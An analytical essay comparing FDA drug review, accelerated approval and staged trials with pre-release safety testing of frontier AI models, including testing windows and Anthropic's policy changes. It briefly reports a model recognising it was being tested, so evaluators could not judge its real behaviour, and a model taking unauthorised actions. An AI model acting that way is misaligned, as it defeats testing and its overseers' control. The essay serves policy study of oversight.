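A review can be fast because the agency has more staff or the drug is clearly good, and neither is a reason to expect harm. These studies therefore don't show that fast review is dangerous, and the evidence on speed itself is mixed.

In 2002, GAO found that about 3.1 percent of the new drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the fee law took effect were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. The later figure combines 1.6 percent for approvals from 1993 to 1996 with 5.3 percent for approvals from 1997 to 2000. Because so few drugs were withdrawn, the result depends heavily on which years are compared.

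Reports of side effects provide more cases to study. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no significant link between shorter reviews and serious side effects. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) used the same kind of reports but found more serious side effects among drugs with faster reviews. Both results depend on a voluntary reporting system that misses most cases, and on how the researchers adjusted for differences between drugs.

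Frank and colleagues (2014) followed 748 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009. Within 16 years of approval, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the fee law had received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. This comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because the mix of drugs changed over those decades and the FDA's readiness to issue warnings may have changed too.

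*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence for separating the effects of speed from those of deadline pressure. It covers all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them (32 percent) had at least one safety event after approval, and the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications.

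Products that the FDA approved within 60 days of their deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other products (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of the others (interval 0.24 to 0.87). The lower rate after the fastest reviews suggests that speed alone is not dangerous.

The drugs that the FDA reviewed quickly were probably the easy cases, so their low rate of safety events doesn't mean that the FDA could make other drugs safer by reviewing them in 200 days. Similarly, the late approvals may have been the hard cases. Downing and colleagues adjusted for the type of product, the disease it treats and the approval route, but nobody can fully adjust for how worried the reviewers were. Also, most of the events they counted were warnings, which can show either that monitoring works or that the approval was a mistake.

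There is weak evidence that fast review harms patients, and moderate evidence, from two partly independent sets of researchers, that bunching decisions at a deadline does. If deadline pressure is the problem, the FDA could remove much of it by taking a few extra weeks on doubtful cases, with few drawbacks. It would have to lengthen every review, and give up the benefits of earlier access, only if speed itself were the problem.

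### How long outsiders get with a model

The deadline for testing an AI model is its launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best list of testing windows and runs to April 2026. Miclchen had an AI model compile the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the result. The last two rows of the table add the windows for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI's system card and SecureBio's report. METR, which appears often, is a California non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

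| Model | Released | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began 7 months before launch; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
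| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
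| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

Outside testers had months with the models of 2023 and early 2024, but have had between three days and about three weeks with later ones. The windows have not steadily shrunk since that drop, and two of the longest since then, for GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are fairly recent. The early rows aren't quite comparable with the later ones, because having dozens of individual experts probe successive versions of GPT-4o is different from having one organisation run a set of evaluations. The list also leaves out models whose developers never disclosed a testing time, and nobody knows whether those windows were longer or shorter.

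A short testing window matters less for a small update than for a big jump in ability, and developers now release several updates a year. Testers can also reuse much of their work on the previous model. Running the tests is seldom the slowest step, as Apollo showed by running a single task 10,000 times on GPT-6 Astra. Designing tests that a new model will not recognize as tests takes much longer.

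Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In early tests, the model often wrote that it was being tested, so Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without new experiments. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, those experiments would have taken "a significant amount of time", and Apollo decided to give no formal assessment.

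That was probably more useful to readers than a page of reassuring scores, but it had no effect on the release date. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can send the company a letter, and the drug stays off the market until the company answers it, while an outside evaluator of an AI model can only report that it has no conclusion. The FDA's review period starts when a company submits a complete application, so a late application means a late decision. AI testing is usually scheduled backwards from the launch, so if the developer finishes the model late and keeps the launch date, the testers have less time. Anthropic described the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice".

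The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, suggests a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before launch, but its evaluation took three weeks. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the suggested time. The developers' own teams may have had much longer with all of these models.

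No study comparable to the work on drug deadlines yet links the length of an AI model's testing window to later harm. Such a study would be hard to do with so few models. Suppose that seven of the 14 models in the table had short windows, seven had long ones, and five of the 14 later caused a serious incident. Even if window length had no effect, at least four of those five would have had short windows about 13 percent of the time. Developers might also give testers longer with the models that worry them most, which would make long windows look dangerous, much as decisions on doubtful drugs may cluster at the FDA's deadlines. Researchers would need developers to disclose the testing window for every model, including those that caused no trouble.

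### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Competition is the usual explanation for short testing periods, since a developer that tests for an extra month may launch after its rivals. It can also change what a company promises to do when tests reveal a problem. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

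Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a restriction if the others did but loses by accepting it alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits in the policy that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions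 to avoid slowing development*.

The release-or-wait inequality gives this argument less support than one might expect. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival releases an equally useful model with the same defect as soon as a developer decides to wait. Waiting then prevents half as much harm, because half of the time the rival's model causes the harm anyway. Users also lose half as much benefit, because half of the time they have the rival's model. In the earlier example with the larger irreversible harm, waiting prevented 55 units of harm and deprived users of 40 units of benefit. Those figures become 27.5 and 20, so waiting is still better for the public. The developer is worse off, however, because its customers may leave.

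Releasing a model before testing is complete can be better for the public than delaying it if a rival's model is more dangerous, or if falling behind would reduce the developer's influence on later and riskier models. Anthropic claims that both are true of its situation. It may be right, but any company in a race can make the same claims, and outsiders have little way to check them.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The policy sets public goals for Anthropic's safety work, which the company describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments.

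Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. The company must make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but it also judges whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's commitments are firmest when it has a clear lead, and that the policy barely covers the most likely case, in which a close rival has weaker protections. He also reports a defence of the risk reports by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argues that people have less reason to play down what they find if their report can't block a release. That is a fair point about the reports, but it doesn't answer the objection that the policy has no gate.

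### Anthropic delays its next model

In late July 2026, Anthropic reported two incidents and stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also held back GPT-6 Astra for about a month that summer.

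On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is paused for six weeks, according to the paragraph of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A separate pause in releases has no stated length. News reports disagreed about the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a public release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) applied the six weeks to training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)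 also led with releases.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
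| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself |

Johnson quotes the essay's passages on release and internal deployment, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the 14-day wait. The six-week delay got most of the attention, but it gives testers no extra time with a finished model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The other delays can give them that time. The 14-day wait is the closest to a guaranteed testing window, although it is only half as long as the EU code suggests and Anthropic can drop it at any time.

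Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

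Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had only finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks and the computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without seeing its original schedule. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading doesn't show that caution is profitable, but it is evidence against the assumption that share prices always fall when a company slows down.

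Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if the industry's best practice is still far from adequate, because rivals copy the speed as well as the practice.

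Shared limits on model capability would address the collective action problem more directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt the same limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve.

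Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve problems. So a developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would also adopt the limits on its own. A company that stopped at a limit while a rival crossed it would face the same choice that Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

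## Approval on early evidence, with proof required later

Since 1992, the FDA has used accelerated approval, mostly for cancer drugs, to let companies sell a drug on condition that they later prove its benefit. Patients get the drug years sooner, but some of them take a drug that turns out not to help. The number who do depends on how quickly companies finish the required trials and how the FDA responds when a trial fails.

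### From surrogate to proof

Accelerated approval is open only to drugs for serious conditions that existing treatments don't handle well. The company first tests the drug against a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for how long or how well patients live. The FDA has to judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a phrase quoted in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research. It doesn't have to know that the surrogate does predict that benefit.

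For cancer, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Another is progression-free survival, the time patients live before their cancer gets worse. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so if they shrink in 40 of 100 treated patients, the drug almost certainly caused it, and the trial needs no comparison group. To show that patients live longer, researchers need a second group without the drug and must wait until many people in both groups have died.

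The early trials are small. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later made permanent. The trials behind the first decision had a median of 143 patients, and 69 percent had no comparison group.

Once the drug is on sale, the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a real benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company never finishes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug approved for three cancers can lose one approval and stay on the market for the other two.

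A drug can produce a good surrogate result without helping patients live longer or better. A tumour may shrink for a few months and then grow back, or the side effects may take away as much time as the drug adds. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the common cancer surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

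### What the confirmatory trials found

In 2019 Bishal Gyawali and colleagues reviewed all 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between December 1992 and May 2017 (reported in Brennan 2019, *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway*). Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 20 percent of the approvals. Another 20 percent had shown improvement in the same surrogate measure used for approval, and 21 percent in a different surrogate. The rest had no positive confirmatory result, in many cases because the trial was unfinished.

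Gyawali told Brennan that using the same surrogate for approval and for the confirmatory trial is a contradiction, since the confirmatory trial exists to check whether the surrogate was right. The FDA had called the programme a success because only 5 percent of confirmatory trials had failed. Critics from the University of Pennsylvania replied that the agency could keep that number low by choosing which endpoints count. Withdrawals were also rare. In *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*, Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2021) counted six among 93 cancer approvals from the same years.

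A later study, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), identified 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023. It focused on the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which all had more than five years of follow-up, allowing more time for evidence to come in.

| Evidence of longer or better life | Approvals | What the FDA or company did | Approvals |
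|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 20 (43%) | Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Not shown | 19 (41%) | Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| No results yet | 7 (15%) | Still provisional | 7 (15%) |

The 43 percent is higher than Gyawali's 20 percent partly because it includes improvements in quality of life as well as survival. The two halves of the table don't match because the FDA converted at least nine approvals without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Of the 48 conversions over the whole decade, 19 were based on survival and 28 on surrogates, and the FDA granted one despite a negative confirmatory trial. Cliff points out that once the FDA converts an approval, it has much less leverage to get further trials finished or the drug withdrawn.

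Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years across approvals from 2013 to 2017. Part of that fall comes from the method, because they did the study less than 9.9 years after the 2017 approvals and so could not include slow withdrawals from that year.

Tibau and colleagues followed 166 provisional cancer approvals granted from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8, although a quarter of withdrawals took almost eight years or longer. These medians leave out the 34 open cases, some of them old, so the typical wait is longer than they suggest. Drugs that extended survival got regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest. A patient offered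 a drug that has been provisional for five years therefore has some reason to doubt it.

### Patients who could not wait

AIDS activists in the 1980s argued that a person with a year to live can't wait three years for a confirmatory trial, and their pressure helped create the pathway. The cancer figures give their argument some support. In 20 of the 39 approvals in the table with a result, the drug improved or lengthened patients' lives. Someone with no good treatment left might reasonably take an even chance of a useful drug, knowing that the benefit could be a few weeks and the side effects severe.

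Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life early access to cancer drugs gave patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of these patients received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals before the FDA had confirmed a benefit. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life. All of that gain went to the roughly 81,000 patients who took drugs that extended survival, an average of about 11 months each. The other 98,000 received drugs that had not been shown to extend life, including 30,000 whose drugs later lost their approval for that use.

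Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain. Nobody could have known beforehand which three would do so, and a stricter FDA might have delayed them along with the useless ones. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

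The estimate may overstate the benefit of accelerated approval. It assumes that, without this pathway, patients would have waited until each drug won regular approval. But trials recruit faster when joining one is the only way to get the drug, so the proof might have come sooner. Also, when a prescription could have been for any of several uses, Naci and colleagues counted it towards a use with a survival benefit.

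*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than with existing treatments. The paper suggests that regulators could accept such data as confirmation for rarer cancers. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Doctors also don't assign treatments at random, so healthier patients may have received the newer drugs. The suggestion makes most sense where there are too few patients for a randomised trial.

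### Makena

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. Doctors had used its active ingredient, a synthetic hormone, for decades. In a trial published in 2003, 36.3 percent of the women who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 percent on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit looked so clear, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. A combined analysis of five small older studies had also found a benefit, a 42 percent reduction in premature births.

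The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 based on its effect on the length of pregnancy, a surrogate for the baby's health. The company had to complete a larger trial, called PROLONG, to confirm the benefit.

PROLONG began recruiting in 2009, before the approval, and took until 2018 to finish. American doctors already believed in the drug, and few women would accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo when their own doctor could prescribe it. An MDedge commentary cites an estimate that 75 percent of eligible American patients were getting the drug in 2017. The investigators therefore recruited most of their volunteers abroad. The trial included 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries, according to CMA Joule.

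In *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) reported that the drug made no difference to preterm births or to the babies' health. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 percent of women on the drug and 11.5 percent on placebo.

Supporters of the drug made a serious argument that it might still work for the American women who most needed it. The women in PROLONG were at much lower risk than those in the first trial. Only about 22 percent of PROLONG's placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent in the earlier one. About 60 percent of the women in the first trial were Black, and very few in PROLONG were. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal, but five of the six who practised obstetrics voted to keep the drug, according to MDedge. Those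 doctors had no other treatment to offer. However, the supporters' argument could excuse almost any drug that failed a trial outside the original population, and PROLONG was run abroad because the drug was already so popular.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. Covis Pharma, which by then owned the drug, asked for a hearing, and the agency held it two years later. Mark Hudak, a paediatrician on the hearing panel, said it would be "unfair" to keep exposing vulnerable women to a drug that didn't work (Medical Xpress, 2023). In April 2023 the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist ended the approval with immediate effect. Makena had been on sale for 12 years. It took about eight of those years to get the trial result and the rest to decide what to do about it.

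### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Ten of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted against accepting the company's best trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

The FDA had allowed Aduhelm to be sold before its benefit was confirmed, but in 2022 Medicare decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned both the drug and its confirmatory trial in early 2024. Amyloid had some value as a surrogate, since lecanemab, a related drug that also clears it, modestly slowed patients' decline in its own confirmatory trial. But low amyloid readings could not establish whether Aduhelm slowed decline too, and anyone is unlikely to find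 out now that its trial has been abandoned.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the programme in December 2022, while the Makena decision was still pending. The law, as quoted by Tibau and colleagues, now lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. The agency must set the terms of the trial by the time of approval, and the company must report progress about every six months. The law also replaced the long hearing that Covis had used with a shorter procedure of written notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and public comment. An FDA spokesperson told Medical Xpress (2024) that the changes let the agency withdraw such approvals more quickly.

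Some evidence supports requiring confirmatory trials to start early. In the cohort that Tibau and colleagues studied, conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they believe in, so the start date may not explain all of the difference. The rule would also have had a limited effect, because 79 percent of the trials were already running. If the other 21 percent had taken 2.8 years instead of 5.6, the average wait would have dropped by roughly seven months.

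Makena's trial would have passed this test, since it started more than a year before approval. The problem was that it recruited patients too slowly, and a company can meet a requirement to start a trial while enrolling hardly anyone. A stricter rule would require most of the patients to have joined before the drug goes on sale, but it would also delay the drug.

The evidence on faster withdrawal comes almost entirely from one blood-cancer drug, Pepaxto. It received accelerated approval in February 2021, and within months its confirmatory trial suggested that patients on it died sooner. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, the first time it had used the new procedure. That took about seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But the maker had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States, so the agency was under less pressure to keep it approved.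 It is too early to know whether the reform has changed the share of drugs that prove useful, because most approvals since 2022 have not had the five years of follow-up that Liu and colleagues required.

### Faster approval in 2025 and 2026

While the FDA applied these stricter follow-up rules, it also made the first approval easier. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months. That November its leaders described a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to very rare genetic diseases, under which success in several patients in a row could support approval, with data collection afterwards. In February 2026 the agency made a single main trial the new default for ordinary approvals.

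Makena's history raises doubts about that last policy. The drug had one impressive randomised trial, support from older studies and a believable biological explanation, which is roughly the evidence that Prasad and Makary now consider sufficient. A second trial found no benefit. Accelerated approval required the company to run that second trial, whereas a drug that gets regular approval on one trial may never be tested in another.

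### The pilot for digital health devices

In January 2026 the FDA began taking requests to join a pilot that lets companies offer some medical devices before the agency has authorised them. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, it covers digital health devices in general, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. People sometimes describe it more narrowly, as a scheme for generative AI. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

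A company in the pilot asks the FDA not to enforce certain rules, which can include the requirement for authorisation before sale and the usual rules for research on patients. In return, the device must not pose a potentially serious risk, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and the company may offer the device on these terms only within a new Medicare payment scheme. Patients must be told that their device is in the pilot, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

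The FDA asks applicants for data supporting a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, a lower standard than that of accelerated approval, which requires a measured effect on a surrogate. For the follow-up, the agency suggests that applicants submit performance goals, a statistical plan, interim reports (for example, every six months) and a proposed date for a normal application.

Dexcom became the first participant in July, with a programme that uses glucose readings and AI to advise people with diabetes or prediabetes. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective. By late August the pilot had four participants. MedTech Dive reported that one of them, Limbic, offers talking therapy by telephone, using an AI voice agent overseen by a clinician.

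The data on Limbic's service may not show whether it works. People tend to seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many improve over the next few months with or without treatment. If 60 percent of Limbic's patients feel better after three months, that figure means little without an estimate of how many similar patients would have improved anyway. The FDA's page mentions performance goals but doesn't require a comparison group, which a depression trial needs even though some cancer trials can do without one.

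The FDA can reverse its decision on these devices more easily than it could with Makena. It has only declined to enforce some rules, not approved the devices, so it could presumably resume enforcement without a withdrawal hearing. It has not said what result would lead it to do so.

The pilot does not settle how the FDA will treat generative AI in general. In August the FDA published a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking about testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. It had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed widely.

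### Early evidence for general AI models

Developers of general AI models also release them based on surrogate measures. They use benchmark scores to estimate how useful a model will be at real work, and results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to estimate how well its safeguards will hold up against real attackers. Cancer researchers can check a surrogate by comparing it with survival across many trials, and Gyawali and colleagues want the FDA to keep a public database of how well each surrogate predicts survival. AI has no established practice of comparing test results before release with harm afterwards.

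Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in May 2025, was an early example of a model released with an admitted gap in the evidence. Anthropic's policy at the time required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one test, novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the policy's threshold, but could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models.

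Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under the stronger protections. Classifiers monitored conversations and blocked dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear content, and tighter security protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the protections if further study showed the model didn't need them. OpenAI used much the same reasoning for its ChatGPT agent that July.

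Anthropic was in one respect more cautious than the FDA is with accelerated approval, because it assumed that an unproven danger was real, while the FDA gives an unproven drug the benefit of the doubt about whether it works. Anthropic's assumption makes sense when a mistake could kill many people who never used the product. But it protects the public only if the safeguards work, and the evidence that they do also came from tests before release.

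A written plan is also a surrogate, and possibly a poor one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, from February 2026, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. Four people with access to AI models completed the core sequence, as did five with only the internet. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, and it provides little evidence about the stronger models released since. Still, as with Makena, the first test showed a large effect, and a test closer to the real outcome showed no detectable effect.

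Provisional releases of AI models lack most of the conditions that the FDA attaches to a drug:

| | Accelerated approval | Digital device pilot | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | Effect on a surrogate | Reasonable expectation of benefit | Knowledge tests, written plans |
| Still unproved | Longer or better life | Whether the device works | Real help to a weapon-maker; strength of safeguards |
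| Follow-up study | Confirmatory trial on agreed terms | Data plan with performance goals | Further evaluation, no named study |
| Due date | Set for each trial | Proposed by the company | None |
| If it fails | FDA can withdraw approval | FDA can enforce the rules again | Nothing tied to a result |

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule, but no result in them automatically leads to a restriction. A developer could fix this by stating at launch which test results would restrict access, and by when. For example, it might give an outside team 60 days to attack the biology classifiers with a fixed set of dangerous questions. If the team found one method that worked on most of the questions, and the developer couldn't fix it within two weeks, only vetted users would keep access to the model's advanced biology capabilities. These numbers are invented, and a real version would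 need someone other than the developer to judge the result, since a developer might dispute a bad one, as Makena's owner did when it argued that the drug's failed trial was not conclusive.

The timing of follow-up drug trials would be harder to copy for AI. A confirmatory cancer trial takes about three years, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A follow-up study of a single model would often end after most customers had switched to a newer one. The classifiers and monitoring around a model change less between releases, so a developer could apply the follow-up requirement to those safeguards and restrict every model that relies on them if a study fails.

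## Releasing in stages, from internal use to the public

A staged rollout can produce evidence sooner than a follow-up study, because the developer gives the product to a small group first and widens access as results come in. Early users will reveal something only if the developer designs the stage to find it, a condition that the release-or-wait example assumed was met.

### What a stage needs

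A useful stage has a limited group of users, something to measure, a rule for expanding or stopping the release, and enough time for harm to appear before the next group starts. A London drug trial in 2006 had a small group but left almost no time between volunteers' doses.

The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. It had shown no detectable toxic effects in preclinical studies. On 13 March 2006, a contract research company gave it to people for the first time. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes the events hour by hour. Six healthy men got the drug and two got a placebo, with infusions starting 10 minutes apart. Five of the six developed a severe headache, after a median of an hour, and all six soon had back pain. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They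 all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and the Royal Statistical Society (2007) noted that some of the men had long-term effects.

If volunteers start *g* minutes apart and the first sign of harm takes *L* minutes to appear, about *L*/*g* + 1 people have had the drug before anyone knows something is wrong. With *L* = 60 and *g* = 10, that is seven of the eight men. If the company had dosed one man a day, the first man on the drug would have fallen ill before anyone else received it. Blood test results also came too late to guide doctors in the first hours, because under the trial's protocol an outside laboratory analysed the samples eight hours after the infusion.

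The protocol allowed the company to dose everyone within two hours. According to a 2006 BMJ news story, *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, a working group of the Academy of Medical Sciences thought it was usual to treat one person and then wait. The British regulator replied that the two-hour plan had seemed reasonable because of the large safety margin. But that margin came from the earlier evidence, and a first stage is meant to limit the damage if that evidence is wrong.

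That December, an expert panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). According to MedPath, the changes that followed included staggered dosing and a starting dose based on the lowest amount expected to have any effect in people. Staggering reduces the number of people harmed but doesn't protect the first volunteer, who depends on the lower dose.

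### Risk inside the company

The first people to use an AI model are the people who built it. METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that safety policies built around a check before public release start too late. A powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it while working as an agent. A check before release makes sense for a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer.

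METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and disclose what they found. It still thought testing before public release was probably necessary. It also pointed out that a company can end the risk of misuse by switching a service off, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the model's weights. Holding back a finished model therefore prevents less harm than the simple sum in the release-or-wait inequality suggests.

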